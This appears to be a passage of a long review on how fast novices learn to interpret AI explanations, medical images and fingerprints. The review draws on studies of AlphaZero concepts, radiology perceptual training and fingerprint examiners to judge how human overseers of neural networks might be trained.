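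A chess experiment came closer to teaching people about the inside of a network. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. They searched its network for concepts that influence its plans and contain information missing from human games, then kept only those that another AI system could learn from examples. Each concept is a direction in the network's activity, like a sparse autoencoder feature. The teaching material was a set of chess positions in which the concept matters, which played the same role as natural exemplars for an image classifier.

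Four grandmasters attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred line of play for those puzzles, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four improved, by between 6 and 42 percentage points. Each player attempted only 12 to 16 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's play and the same number afterwards. The published percentages correspond to a total of 13 correct answers out of 52 before and 24 out of 52 after.

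That is a large improvement for so little teaching, but some of it may not be due to the lesson. The later puzzles were different and could have been easier, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty may have varied. No group solved both sets without the lesson in between. The learning was also uneven. For one concept, which involved giving up material for space, a player found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed a similar one afterwards.

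An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. Because AlphaZero is so strong, grandmasters could score higher either by playing better chess or by getting better at predicting AlphaZero. They often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but then chose a different one, so they may have known more about how it plays than their scores measured. The lessons used ordinary chess notation, which grandmasters read fluently, so the experiment did not test skill at reading explanations.

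The experiment is partly encouraging for non-expert oversight, because people learned something from a direction in a network with only four teaching examples per concept. But they were some of the best chess players in the world and could relate each example to a lifetime of chess knowledge. A novice looking at a feature visualization has much less knowledge to relate it to.

### Learning a task from a model

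Other researchers have used models as teachers and then tested whether people got better at the task itself. Sometimes people improve without practice. *Cardiac Rhythm Device Identification Using Neural Networks* describes two models of pacemaker that even most expert cardiologists struggle to tell apart in images. A neural network's heatmap highlighted the feature that distinguishes them, and people found the task straightforward once someone pointed it out.

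Most patterns are harder to teach. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, tried to teach people to spot fake hotel reviews, written by people who had never stayed at the hotel. A simple model could do this with 86% accuracy. Five groups of 80 people each took a different tutorial, and a sixth group took none. One tutorial was a list of guidelines drawn from scientific papers. Three others used ten example reviews. For each review, people guessed whether it was genuine, then saw the right answer and the model's answer, with the ten words that most influenced the model's answer highlighted. The fifth combined guidelines and examples.

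Everyone then judged 20 new reviews without help. People who had taken a tutorial got about 60% right, better than the untrained group but far below the model. Only the guidelines and the randomly chosen examples gave a statistically significant improvement. Examples that an algorithm had selected to cover the model's most important words did no better than random ones.

Lai and colleagues scored people's answers against the truth, so they measured skill at the task. An earlier study, in which 16 graduate students thought aloud as they worked, suggests that people often picked up the model's habits instead. Of the 12 who had seen examples, 7 relied on memorising words or matching patterns. One summed up the lesson as "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive". All 12 were confused about why the model had highlighted those words. "Chicago" is a sensible clue because people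 who imagine a stay tend to name the city instead of specific places. But the tutorial didn't explain this, and someone who has only memorised the word will have trouble with reviews of hotels in Boston.

Tutorials and explanations from a more accurate model do not necessarily help people more. Lai and colleagues compared those from their simple model, which weighs individual words, with those from BERT, a neural network that was 91% accurate. People performed better with the simple model's tutorials and explanations, probably because a list of important words describes that model well but captures only part of what BERT does.

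More recent studies have not found a reliable way to train people either. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people to find the faulty part of an electrical circuit in as few tests as possible. The strategy is to choose the test that splits the possible fault locations most evenly. A machine learning system had learned this strategy as logical rules, which large language models turned into plain-English explanations. The experiment therefore did not involve predicting a neural network. The final test included two new tasks that call for the same strategy, finding a blockage in a system of water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list.

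All 144 people in the analysis practised with feedback. One group also got the machine-written explanations, another got short expert-written explanations, and the third got neither. The three groups did not differ significantly in any of the settings. In an exploratory analysis, the expert explanations helped people who had done well on their first circuit problem, but the machine-written ones did not. Language models acting as judges had rated the machine-written style more highly than hand-written templates. Ai and colleagues think the machine-written explanations were too long and complicated for the task. Their experiment measured task skill and its transfer. The results suggest that a course should not assume that explanations add much to practice with feedback.

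More encouragingly, people learned to classify images of butterflies and black holes better from model-generated transitions between two categories than from unpaired images, according to a review summary in *PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark for AI-assisted peer review.

### Learning to use an explanation that stays on the screen

A test of skill at reading explanations has to include explanations. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) ran such a test with 1,058 people, who had no training beyond a short guide. They guessed the ages of people in photographs and were wrong by 10.0 years on average on their own, and by 8.4 when they saw a model's guess. Adding an explanation, in the form of a heatmap over the photograph, made no significant difference. The average error was 8.0 years with a genuine heatmap, 8.5 with one from a flawed model and 8.7 with one that highlighted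 random parts of the background.

These differences are in the hoped-for direction, but they are too small to rule out chance. A few participants noticed the bad heatmaps, and one described them as "totally out of whack, like on the wall". But the model's guesses were equally good whichever heatmap came with them, so people could ignore the heatmaps with little loss of accuracy. The experiment measured how accurately people guessed ages with help, and the heatmaps may have contained little useful information for that task.

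Chu and colleagues write that extensive training in interpreting the heatmaps might change the result, and they call for research on it. But they note that earlier training in a different task had not improved people's performance when they could also see the model's predictions. They also suggest showing users a model's common errors, which would teach them how the model behaves rather than how to read heatmaps.

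In Lai and colleagues' second experiment, people took a tutorial and then judged whether reviews were genuine or deceptive. The model's important words were highlighted, in green for genuine and red for deceptive. People got more than 70% right, compared with about 60% without highlights. But everyone in the experiment had taken the tutorial, so untrained people might have used the colours just as well.

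*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing trained reading. Its 200 participants saw a jagged curve with one stretch highlighted and predicted whether an AI would put it in class A or class B. The "AI" was a fixed rule that chose A if the curve had a peak at a certain place and B if it had a valley there. The place changed from curve to curve, and similar peaks and valleys appeared elsewhere, so participants needed the highlighting to know where to look. They did 20 trials with feedback and then 20 without it, and saw the highlighting in all 40.

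When the highlighting was in exactly the right place, people predicted an average of 69% of the answers in the final 20 trials. The group's average had risen above chance by the seventh practice trial, but some people did very well while others stayed near chance. When the experimenters shifted the highlighting so that only 70% of it covered the right stretch, the average fell to 54% and nobody scored above 75%, despite twenty rounds of feedback. The design measured people's ability to read the highlighting together with their knowledge of a single rule, so it doesn't show whether the successful participants could have read the highlighting for a different AI.

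Baer and colleagues also asked people to describe the rule. Even with perfect highlighting, only 14 of 51 named the right one, and some people who predicted well described a wrong one. In the survey about branches and water, by contrast, people could name a feature but had trouble predicting its activations. Testing trainees only on their descriptions could therefore underestimate or overestimate how well they predict.

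Training on two-choice trials may also just make people better at shortcuts, such as choosing by category or by exclusion. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* describes a control for this, which replaces the strongly activating reference images with ones that reveal almost nothing about the unit. If people still score above chance, they must be using a shortcut. Running this control before and after a course would show how much of any improvement came from shortcuts.

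Finally, reading an explanation depends on knowing the subject. In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) asked 96 English speakers to judge whether a classifier had correctly identified handwritten digits. Three similar examples from the classifier's training data accompanied each digit as an explanation. Participants had seen a reference image of every numeral, but they were slower with numerals from the Kannada script of southern India than with familiar ones, and had more trouble telling the classifier's right answers from its wrong ones. They could not easily tell whether an odd-looking stroke was normal variation or turned the numeral into a different one. An overseer without a machine learning background would face the same difficulty with, for example, a network that classifies tissue samples, and might need to learn about tissue before learning to read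 the explanations.

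## How quickly can novices learn to read medical images?

Novices can learn to answer one narrow question about a medical image within hours. In the best case, the most able novices matched radiologists after roughly an hour of practice. On harder images, novices improved and then stalled well below that level. What they learned usually carried over to new images of the same kind. Few experimenters tested people again after a delay, and those who did got mixed results. Most participants knew no medicine, so they are a reasonable stand-in for overseers who know no machine learning.

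### The method

Chen, HolcDorf and colleagues (2017), in *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs*, taught 142 people, mostly students, to spot hip fractures. Their procedure is typical of perceptual training:

1. The screen shows an X-ray of one hip.
2. The participant presses a key for "fracture" or "no fracture".
3. A right answer earns a point. After a wrong one, the same X-ray comes back, with arrows pointing to the fracture if there is one.
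4. The next hip appears.

People spent an average of 2.77 seconds on each X-ray, so they could view hundreds in one sitting. Nobody gave them rules for what a fracture looks like. The idea is that people can tell men's faces from women's at a glance by combining many unreliable cues, most of which they would struggle to list, and that they might learn to recognize fractures the same way.

Radiologists usually learn as apprentices instead (Johnston, Ji and colleagues, 2020, *Perceptual Learning of Appendicitis Diagnosis in Radiological Images*). Trainees see whichever cases reach the hospital while they are there, and they may find out only much later whether they were right.

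### Hips, appendixes, lungs and livers

Two of Chen and colleagues' six groups took a test before training and averaged 56%, barely above guessing. After training, all six groups took a test on new X-rays, and those that had practised more generally scored higher. Practice ranged from 200 trials in the first group to 1,280 over two days in the last. *Evaluating the effectiveness of different perceptual training methods* (Marris, Perfors and colleagues, 2023) reports that the last group averaged about 90%, compared with 94% for experts.

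The claim that novices can match radiologists within an hour applies only to the five best people in each group. Chen and colleagues estimated that the best novices would need 1,121 images, or about 52 minutes. They chose the five on the first half of the final test and scored them on the second half, which guards against picking people who were just lucky. No group practised for exactly that long, so the estimate comes from a straight line fitted to groups that did 640 trials in one day and a group that did 1,280 over two days. A night's sleep may have helped the two-day group. The 52 minutes also appears to include only the time spent looking at X-rays, not the feedback.

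The average novice never caught up with the radiologists, or even with first- and second-year residents (doctors training as radiologists). The novice averages exclude nine people who never scored above 50%, because Chen and colleagues assumed they weren't trying. They may be right, but anyone planning a course needs to know how many people learn nothing from it.

Appendicitis seems somewhat harder for novices to recognize. Johnston and colleagues showed people single slices from abdominal scans, and radiologists got more than 90% right. Novices improved over a few hours, and what they learned carried over to new scans and to scans turned upside down or left to right. *Multiple expressions of "expert" abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning* (DiGirolamo, DiDominica and colleagues, 2023) gives these novices' accuracy on new scans as 80%.

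Lung tumours are harder still. In *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs*, Sha, Toh and colleagues (2020) trained 60 people on four consecutive days, with 180 trials a day. Each trial showed two chest X-rays side by side, and people clicked on the one they thought contained a tumour. They saw the answer, clicked where they thought the tumour was, and then saw its true outline. The tests showed one X-ray at a time and asked whether the patient had cancer. Before training, people did no better than chance, but afterwards their $d'$ on new X-rays was about 0.8.

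To compare this with the hips, suppose that someone making yes-or-no judgments has no response bias and gets a proportion $p$ right. Their hit rate is then $p$ and their false-alarm rate is $1-p$, so

$$d' = z(p) - z(1-p) = 2z(p).$$

A $d'$ of 0.8 corresponds to about 66% correct, and 90% on the hips to a $d'$ of about 2.6. People learned nothing about the subtlest tumours that transferred to new X-rays. After four days, they said "cancer" to 41% of new X-rays with such tumours and to 41% of healthy lungs.

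Marris and colleagues had ninety people grade the fat in a liver from ultrasound images on a scale from 1 to 7, a task that even trainee radiologists find difficult. They did four sessions of 100 trials, which took about an hour in all. On new livers, their average error fell from about 1.9 grades to about 1.2, while experts were off by about 0.75. Most of the learning happened in the first session. In the last 20 trials of each session, the average errors were 1.36, 1.16, 1.11 and 1.07 grades, and the improvements after the second session were too small to be statistically significant.

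People did well with hips but stalled with livers because reading liver images takes more reasoning. Marris and colleagues asked their experts how they graded the liver images and found that they were reasoning as well as looking. An expert might notice from the blood vessels that the operator had set the ultrasound machine's gain (its amplification) too high, and then read the other cues differently. With hips, the fracture is always in roughly the same place, and a novice can compare the image with a mental picture of a healthy hip without knowing how X-rays work.

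Feature visualizations probably fall somewhere in between. Anyone can recognise fur, but some of the strange colours and repeated shapes come from the method used to generate the image, and a reader who doesn't know this may think the unit responds to them. A bigger difference is that Chen and colleagues' participants practised the same category hundreds of times, whereas someone reading feature visualizations meets a new category with every unit.

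### Learning the category or memorising the pictures

People's scores can rise during practice just because they remember the answers, so Sha and colleagues designed their experiment to distinguish memorising from learning to read that kind of image. Some people practised on 30 pairs of X-rays, seeing each pair six times a day, and others practised on 60 pairs, seeing each pair three times a day. Some of the test images had the tumour cut out, and others showed only a small square around it.

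| Image in the final test | $d'$, practised X-rays | $d'$, new X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Whole X-ray, after practice on 30 pairs | 1.29 | 0.79 |
| Whole X-ray, after practice on 60 pairs | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| X-ray with the tumour cut out | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| Small square containing the tumour | 0.32 | 0.27 |

These are averages of the published group scores, weighted by group size. More repetition made people better at the X-rays they had practised on, but both groups did about equally well on new ones. The third row shows that people could often tell that a familiar X-ray came from a cancer patient even when the tumour was no longer in it, because they had learned incidental details such as a slightly darker rib cage. Those details didn't help with new X-rays, which is why tests need to use new images.

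The small square wasn't much use either, but people did better with a square twice as wide, including on new X-rays. Sha and colleagues conclude that people had learned to see the contrast between a tumour and the tissue immediately around it.

Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015), in *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers*, trained pigeons to read medical images by giving them food for pecking the correct one of two coloured buttons. After a mistake, the bird saw the same image again until it got it right. The birds were then tested on new images to see how much they had relied on memorising. With microscope images of breast tissue, they went from 50% to 85% correct in 15 days at telling benign from malignant, and then scored 85% on new images, compared with 87% on familiar ones. With microcalcifications, tiny calcium deposits that can indicate cancer on a breast X-ray, they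 scored 84% on familiar images and 72% on new ones.

The third task was to say whether a visible mass on a mammogram was benign or malignant, which is hard for radiologists too. After 80 days of practice, two of the four birds had reached about 80% accuracy on the practice images. But on new images, the four birds averaged 50% on the first day of testing and 44% over the next four. They had apparently memorised the 20 practice images, which is well within the ability of a species that can remember more than 1,800 pictures. Someone who saw only the training scores of the two best birds would have wrongly concluded that they were slowly learning to diagnose cancer.

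Even the success with breast tissue was partly due to a shortcut, because the malignant samples tended to be darker and have more contrast. When Levenson and colleagues removed colour differences and evened out the brightness, another four birds learned the practice images just as well but did noticeably worse on new ones, though still better than chance. The four birds' pooled votes separated benign from malignant almost perfectly, but the birds had already practised on all of those images.

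Chen and colleagues found no difference between showing 320 hips twice and showing 640 hips once, so repeating images may help when a collection is small. They also expected people to learn faster from difficult X-rays, so they showed one group 62 of them, four times each. This group did significantly worse than the group that had seen 200 ordinary X-rays once. They attributed this to the unrepresentative mix of images, but the group had also seen less than a third as many different hips, so the result may have as much to do with variety as with difficulty.

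### Arrows, rules and adaptive modules

Feedback seems to work better when it shows people where to look. In the appendicitis experiments, people who only found out whether they were right learned little compared with those who also saw an arrow pointing to the appendix.

Marris and colleagues tried to build on this. They had 200 new participants grade 90 practice images of livers in one session. One group saw notes and arrows on three features that the experts said they used, such as the brightness of the lines around blood vessels. A second group learned the features one at a time, a third got both kinds of help, and a fourth got neither. All four groups improved by about the same amount. Arrows are less useful for judging how bright several parts of an image are and what they mean together than for finding the appendix.

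In another of their experiments, people practised comparing two livers of different grades, as Sha and colleagues' participants had compared lungs. People got good at the comparisons, but their error when tested on grading single livers fell by about 0.3 grades, less than half as much as when they had practised that task itself. The two-photograph test of feature visualizations is also a comparison, so practising it may help an overseer less than one would hope.

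Teaching novices verbal rules has also had poor results. According to the review *Effects of visual art observation on technical skills in novice healthcare learners*, novices can learn to detect melanoma by seeing benign and malignant examples side by side, while teaching them the standard checklist has little effect. In *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*, Waite, Grigorian and colleagues (2019) describe similar results for chest X-rays. Students who learned to inspect the parts of the image in a fixed order looked at more of it but didn't interpret it any better.

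The psychologist Philip Kellman and colleagues have turned this kind of practice into software called perceptual and adaptive learning modules. The module that DiGirolamo and colleagues used covers five categories of skin tissue under the microscope: normal, two kinds of inflammation, injury or repair, and abnormal growth. After each answer, the program highlights the diseased area. It chooses what to show next based on the person's speed and accuracy and how long ago they last saw each category. It stops showing a category once the person has identified it correctly and quickly enough three times in a row.

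Twenty students with no medical training took 45 minutes on average to retire all five categories, where a category was retired after three correct answers in a row. They then classified 42% of new images correctly, compared with 20% for guessing, so they had learned something but were far from mastering the task. This is partly because three correct answers in a row can be luck. Someone who gets 40% of a category right and never improves will still get three in a row after about 24 images on average, and these students saw around 60 images per category.

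Medical students seem to learn well from the modules. *Applying perceptual and adaptive learning techniques for teaching introductory histopathology* (Krasne, Hillman and colleagues, 2013) reports the original experiment with the skin module, in which accuracy rose by about 13% after roughly 15 minutes of practice. In *Perceptual learning modules in undergraduate dermatology teaching* (Salava and Salmela, 2022), 39 students did a module on skin diseases before, during and at the end of a dermatology course. Their accuracy, speed and confidence all improved, but some of the improvement may have come from the course itself.

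### A half-second glance, and a test a week later

Radiologists can often sense that an image is abnormal after seeing it for half a second, before they have found anything specific. Researchers call this the "gist of abnormality." An overseer with thousands of units to check would benefit from a similar quick sense of which ones look wrong.

DiGirolamo and colleagues tested for it immediately after the skin module. They flashed each image for half a second, covered it with a scrambled pattern, and asked whether the tissue was normal. On images the students hadn't seen before, $d'$ was 1.03, or roughly 70% correct. Even when the students said they were guessing, $d'$ was 0.78, so they had learned something they weren't aware of knowing. Students who had needed fewer images to master normal tissue were better at spotting abnormal tissue when they felt they knew the answer, which suggests that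 a course should spend time on what normal looks like.

Training produced a much weaker result with mammograms, despite far more practice. The participants in *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms* judged 6,480 images over nine sessions and received feedback only on whether each one was normal. Many of the abnormal mammograms had no visible lesion, because they showed the patient's other breast or dated from years before the cancer appeared. The average $d'$ rose from 0.27 to 0.38, but this increase was not statistically significant. Nine of the 15 participants improved, and their gain of 0.21 was significant when they were analyzed separately. Nearly all participants also became more willing to call an image abnormal.

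A week or so after the last session, the average $d'$ was back to 0.26. Even the nine who had improved kept only about a third of their gain. This is one of the few delayed tests of novices, and it suggests that the skill fades quickly without practice. Chen, Sha, Marris, DiGirolamo and their colleagues all gave their last test at the end of training, so their results don't show whether participants could still read images of hips, lungs, livers or skin a month later.

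Krasne and colleagues retested their medical students and found that they had kept much of what they had gained. The delay was six to seven weeks, according to *Histopathology PALM Training*, a page from Insight LT, a company that offers these modules. But medical students have reasons to keep thinking about diseased tissue. Someone who checks a network a few times a year would be more like the people who forgot the mammograms, and would probably need refresher sessions.

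### What takes years

Waite and colleagues divide a radiologist's work into four steps: noticing something, deciding that it is a sign of disease, working out what kind, and reaching a diagnosis. The novices mostly practised the first two, on images that researchers had made easier to handle. Chen and colleagues cropped each X-ray to a single hip and left out patients with metal implants or bone tumours. Half of their images showed a fracture, so the novices had no reason to lean towards "no fracture", as they would if fractures were rare. Surgeons had confirmed every fracture, so the feedback was reliable.

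Reliable feedback is the only advantage that people learning to read feature visualizations would have over medical students. A computer can give the correct answer for any photograph, so a course could offer unlimited practice at predicting activations. Practice at finding faults is harder to provide because someone has to plant the faults first.

Waite and colleagues put professional radiologists' error rate at about 4% in ordinary practice, where most images are normal, and at about 33% for images that contain an abnormality. The rate for abnormal images has hardly changed in seventy years.

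Experience seems to help most with the images that the novices got wrong. Senior and junior doctors were equally good at finding clearly visible lesions in abdominal scans, but the senior doctors were better at finding faint ones. Fatigue also affects experienced radiologists less. In one experiment that Waite and colleagues describe, residents became less accurate at finding lung nodules after a day's work, while fully qualified radiologists did not.

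Novices can still be far behind radiologists after months of full training on a realistic task. *Radiographers supporting radiologists in the interpretation of screening mammography* tested radiographers, the staff who take the images, after a six-month course in reading mammograms. They caught 73.3% of the cancers but raised false alarms on 49.5% of the healthy cases ($d'$ of about 0.6). American radiologists who had read the same deliberately difficult mammograms in their normal work caught 86.7% and raised false alarms on 38.9% ($d'$ of about 1.4). In *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, trainees who had been reading mammograms for an average of seven months found 53.3% of the suspicious cases, compared with 72.2% for radiologists in their first ten years.

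Trainee radiologists see far more images than any novice in these experiments. DiGirolamo and colleagues cite an estimate that a radiologist has to interpret an image every three or four seconds, eight hours a day, to keep up with the workload. That is about 8,000 images a day, counting each slice of a scan as one image. At that rate, a radiologist would get through the 1,121 hips in about an hour.

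But it isn't clear that reading more cases makes someone more accurate. Clerkin, Brennan and colleagues (2023), in *Radiography advanced practitioners' clinical background*, found that the number of cancers 22 British practitioners caught varied with how many mammograms they read per week and per year, and with their years in the role. In the comparison of radiologists with AI, however, the only significant difference by workload favored those who read fewer cases. Radiologists who read up to 20 cases a week correctly cleared 74.6% of the normal ones, compared with 58.8% for those who read 101 to 200. Neither result proves cause and effect, since hospitals may give more cases to people who are already good, and busy readers may be quicker to call a patient back.

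Johnston and colleagues' novices improved at recognizing appendicitis within hours. But Radiology Business' *Study examines performance of rads, residents in interpreting low-dose appendiceal CT* quotes researchers who believe that doctors' learning curve for such scans "forms gradually over years". These timescales are compatible because an expert had chosen the best slice for the novices, whereas doctors have to find the appendix in the whole scan.

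The skill radiologists gain from all this practice is also quite specific. In experiments that Waite and colleagues review, radiologists were no better than laypeople at finding Waldo in the children's books, and experience did not affect how well they found hospitals on a map. But they can learn a related skill quickly. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of abbreviated breast MRI (abMRI) interpretation training*, people who already read mammograms trained for one day in a shortened form of breast MRI. They did not match readers with long experience of MRI, but their accuracy was within the published range for the full scan, and they were still improving during the test.

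## How long does it take to learn to compare fingerprints?

Learning to compare fingerprints about as well as a qualified examiner seems to take between six months and a few years of full-time work. In the first months, some trainees become more cautious without getting better at telling prints apart. Lessons lasting a few minutes can help, but they usually close only a small part of the gap between novices and examiners.

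Fingerprints, unlike hips and livers, resemble feature visualizations in that examiners constantly see new fingers, much as readers of feature visualizations see new units. Examiners therefore have to learn a way of looking that works on fingers they have never seen.

### What examiners do

A print left by accident at a crime scene is often smudged, distorted and incomplete. An examiner compares it with a clean print, usually taken by the police with ink or a scanner, and decides whether both came from the same finger. Software can search a database for likely matches, but a person makes the final comparison. Kellman, Mnookin and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints* that larger databases may make that comparison harder, because they are more likely to contain a very similar print from the wrong person.

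Examiners start with the overall flow of the ridges, such as a loop or a whorl. Many people share these patterns, so a pattern can rule a finger out but can't identify it. The examiner then looks for places where a ridge ends or splits in two, and sometimes for details as small as sweat pores. Examiners have no agreed measure of how much similarity is enough to declare a match. *Fact or friction* (Stevenage and Pitfield, 2016) reports that countries have required from 7 to 16 matching points, and that current practice leaves the decision to the examiner.

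Examiners get some feedback when a second examiner checks their conclusions, but colleagues can agree on a wrong answer. In 2004, an FBI analyst matched a print from the Madrid bombings to an American, Brandon Mayfield, and three more examiners confirmed the match. The Spanish police later traced the print to another man.

### Experts, trainees and novices

A 2011 study by the psychologists Jason Tangen and Matthew Thompson and the fingerprint expert Duncan McCarthy compared 37 Australian examiners with 37 students. The researchers used simulated crime-scene prints, so they knew which finger had made each one. Some pairs of prints matched. For others, the researchers searched a national database to find a very similar print from a different person.

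Kellman and colleagues report that the examiners missed 7.88% of the matching pairs and wrongly declared a match for 0.68% of the similar non-matching pairs. These rates give a $d'$ of about 3.9, which is approximate because the examiners made only three false matches. In a larger test, 169 examiners missed 7.5% of matches and had a false-match rate of 0.1%.

The students wrongly declared a match for about 55% of the pairs that looked alike but didn't match. Examiners are therefore especially good at rejecting look-alikes. Readers of feature visualizations would need a similar skill to tell a unit that responds to fur from one that responds to dogs' heads, since the images for both may show furry heads.

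*Human Matching Performance of Genuine Crime Scene Latent Fingerprints* (Thompson, Tangen and McCarthy, 2014) reports a follow-up experiment with 37 experts, 8 intermediate trainees, 9 new trainees and 37 novices. The intermediate trainees had no qualification and averaged 3.5 years' experience, yet they were about as accurate as the experts, who averaged 17.5 years. The new trainees had taken a five-week full-time course or had six months' experience. They were no better than novices at telling matching prints from similar non-matching ones, but they were more reluctant to declare a match.

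Eight and nine people are too few to show exactly when the skill appears. The prints also came from real cases, so nobody could be certain of the right answers. Still, the result is a warning to anyone who plans to train overseers in a few weeks and judge them by how careful they have become.

### Why caution can look like skill

Suppose a novice correctly declares a match for 75% of matching pairs and wrongly declares one for 55% of look-alikes. After a course, the figures are 51% and 30%. False matches have fallen by nearly half, but missed matches have nearly doubled, and the novice is no better at telling matching pairs from look-alikes. $d'$ is about 0.55 both times, and if half the pairs match, the novice gets about 60% right both times. Counting only false matches would make the course look effective.

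Researchers often measure response bias, the leaning towards one answer, with a number called $C$:

$$C = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(\text{hit rate}) + z(\text{false-alarm rate})].$$

A $C$ of zero means no leaning, and a positive $C$ means a leaning towards "no match". The novice in this example moved from about −0.40 to about +0.25. Reporting $C$ next to $d'$ shows that the course changed only the novice's willingness to declare a match.

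That change may still be worth having, since a false match can send an innocent person to prison and qualified examiners also lean towards "no match". But an instructor may be able to make students more cautious just by describing what happens when examiners make mistakes. Similarly, a course that dwells on hidden faults could lead overseers to flag more networks without helping them see which ones are faulty.

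### When the learning happens

The only study here that followed the same trainees over time suggests faster progress. In *The emergence of perceptual expertise with fingerprints over time*, Searston and Tangen (2017) tested 24 new trainees every three months during their first year in a fingerprint unit. The trainees improved on all four measures of expertise, mostly in the first three months. Those who scored well early tended to score well later.

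This is hard to reconcile with Thompson and colleagues' finding that new trainees were no better than novices, but both results could be right. Thompson and colleagues tested only nine new trainees, so they could easily have missed a modest improvement. Searston and Tangen's trainees took the tests repeatedly, so they may have become better at the tests themselves. The overall score also averaged percentages of correct answers, which can change with response bias as well as sensitivity.

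Experience beyond the first few years seems to add little. Robson, Tangen and Searston (2021) report in *The effect of expertise, target usefulness and image structure on visual search* that Australian examiners train for five years. They tested 44 qualified examiners with 5 to 40 years' experience, and those with more experience were no better at searching prints.

Stevenage and Pitfield also conclude that years of service made no difference among 12 examiners with 2 to 24 years' experience, but their data don't strongly support this. The published correlation between experience and $d'$ was 0.54, which is fairly large, though not statistically significant with so few people. Nearly all the examiners also had perfect scores, so the test could hardly have distinguished a good examiner from an excellent one.

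Some of what examiners learn is perceptual. *Understanding expertise and non-analytic cognition in fingerprint discriminations made by humans* (Thompson, Tangen and Searston, 2014) summarises experiments in which examiners could judge pairs of prints accurately after seeing them for two seconds or less, even though they describe their work as slow and careful analysis. They were no better than novices at recognising individual prints a few minutes later, and both groups were close to chance. So the examiners' skill does not depend on an unusually good memory for particular prints.

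Expertise doesn't protect examiners from suggestion, however. Stevenage and Pitfield describe an experiment in which five experts re-examined pairs of prints they had previously judged to match. This time, they believed they were looking at the mistaken match from the Mayfield case. Three now said the prints did not match, and a fourth said there was too little evidence to decide. An overseer who hears that a network has already passed an inspection might be influenced in a similar way.

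### What a short lesson can add

Stevenage and Pitfield also tested whether examiners could pass on their method in words. They asked the 12 examiners to talk through a comparison and turned these comments into illustrated slides. They then randomly assigned 54 students either to study the slides or to go straight to the test.

| Group | Matching pairs correct | Non-matching pairs correct | $d'$ | $C$ |
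|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained students | 82% | 64% | 1.44 | −0.30 |
| Students who studied the slides | 86% | 80% | 2.19 | −0.17 |
| Examiners | 99.5% | 100% | 4.58 | 0.03 |

The slides raised $d'$ by 0.75, or about one standard deviation, which is a large effect for such a short lesson. Verbal advice worked better here than it did for people learning to read chest X-rays or detect melanoma, perhaps because the important details of a fingerprint have names and stay in view as long as the reader wants. The trained students may also owe part of their improvement to taking more time. On matching pairs, they typically took 6.2 seconds to answer correctly, compared with 2.3 for untrained students and 15.9 for examiners.

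The trained students still performed far below the examiners. Stevenage and Pitfield suggest that the students stopped looking too early because they didn't know how much similarity was enough, and they had received almost no feedback that could have taught them. Examiners may also use information they can't put into words.

An alternative is to work out mathematically which details people should look for. If two prints share a detail, the value of that evidence depends on how rare the detail is. Suppose that a fraction $f$ of fingers have it, and that it always shows up clearly. If the first print has the detail, a second print from the same finger is certain to have it, while a print from a random finger has it with probability $f$. Sharing the detail is therefore

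$$\frac{P(\text{shared} \mid \text{same finger})}{P(\text{shared} \mid \text{different fingers})} = \frac{1}{f}$$

times as likely if the prints come from the same finger. A detail found on half of all fingers gives a ratio of only 2, but one found on 1% of fingers gives a ratio of 100. Real prints are less tidy because smudges hide details and create false ones.

Growns, Towler and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a lesson of about five and a half minutes, described in *Statistical feature training improves fingerprint-matching accuracy in novices and professional fingerprint examiners*. People first decided whether a shared scar or shared brown hair was better evidence that two photographs showed the same person. They then learned to look for rare fingerprint details, such as dots and small enclosures, and to give less weight to common ones, such as places where a ridge splits. In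 three experiments, 551 people compared pairs of prints before and after training. In the first two experiments, a control group took a short course on resolving conflicts instead of the fingerprint lesson.

| Participants and lesson | $d'$ before | $d'$ after |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: novices, faces and fingerprints | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Experiment 1: novices, conflict resolution | 0.47 | 0.28 |
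| Experiment 2: novices, fingerprints only | 0.80 | about 1.00 |
| Experiment 2: novices, faces and fingerprints | 0.78 | about 0.97 |
| Experiment 2: novices, conflict resolution | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Experiment 3: novices, fingerprints only | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Experiment 3: examiners, fingerprints only | 3.03 | 3.30 |

Experiment 2 gives the best estimate for novices because it had the most people, its groups started out nearly equal, and its control group's performance did not change. An increase of 0.2 in $d'$ is about a third of a standard deviation. For someone with no response bias, it raises accuracy from about 66% to 69%. Growns and colleagues put the novices' improvement at about 9%, but this figure appears to describe only the non-matching pairs, where the whole gain occurred.

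The novices in the third experiment did not improve. With only 52 of them, this may have been chance, and an analysis that pooled novices from all three experiments still found strong evidence of improvement. But the lesson makes little difference compared with becoming an examiner. The gap between novices and examiners in the third experiment was about 2.3, more than ten times the lesson's gain of 0.2.

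More surprisingly, professionals gained too. The 52 examiners had an average of 13 years' experience, yet their $d'$ rose by 0.27, or more than half a standard deviation, and they recognised about 4% more of the matching pairs. Some of this could be due to practice, because no comparison group of examiners took an irrelevant course. However, the same examiners also took a version of the lesson that was about faces, which did not improve their sensitivity and made them more inclined to say "no match", with $C$ rising from 0.12 to 0.32. This makes it less likely that just any short lesson would have had the same benefit.

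All the tests came straight after the lessons, so the experiments do not show how long the improvement lasts. The lesson also depends on rare details being visible in the prints.

A similar lesson might work for feature visualizations. A detail that appears in the images for only a few units is much more informative about a particular unit than the strange colours that appear for many. A computer could count how often each detail occurs across thousands of images, and a course could teach people to look for the uncommon ones. Nobody appears to have tried this, and a rare pattern could still come from the method used to make the image rather than from the unit.

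### Showing novices where experts look

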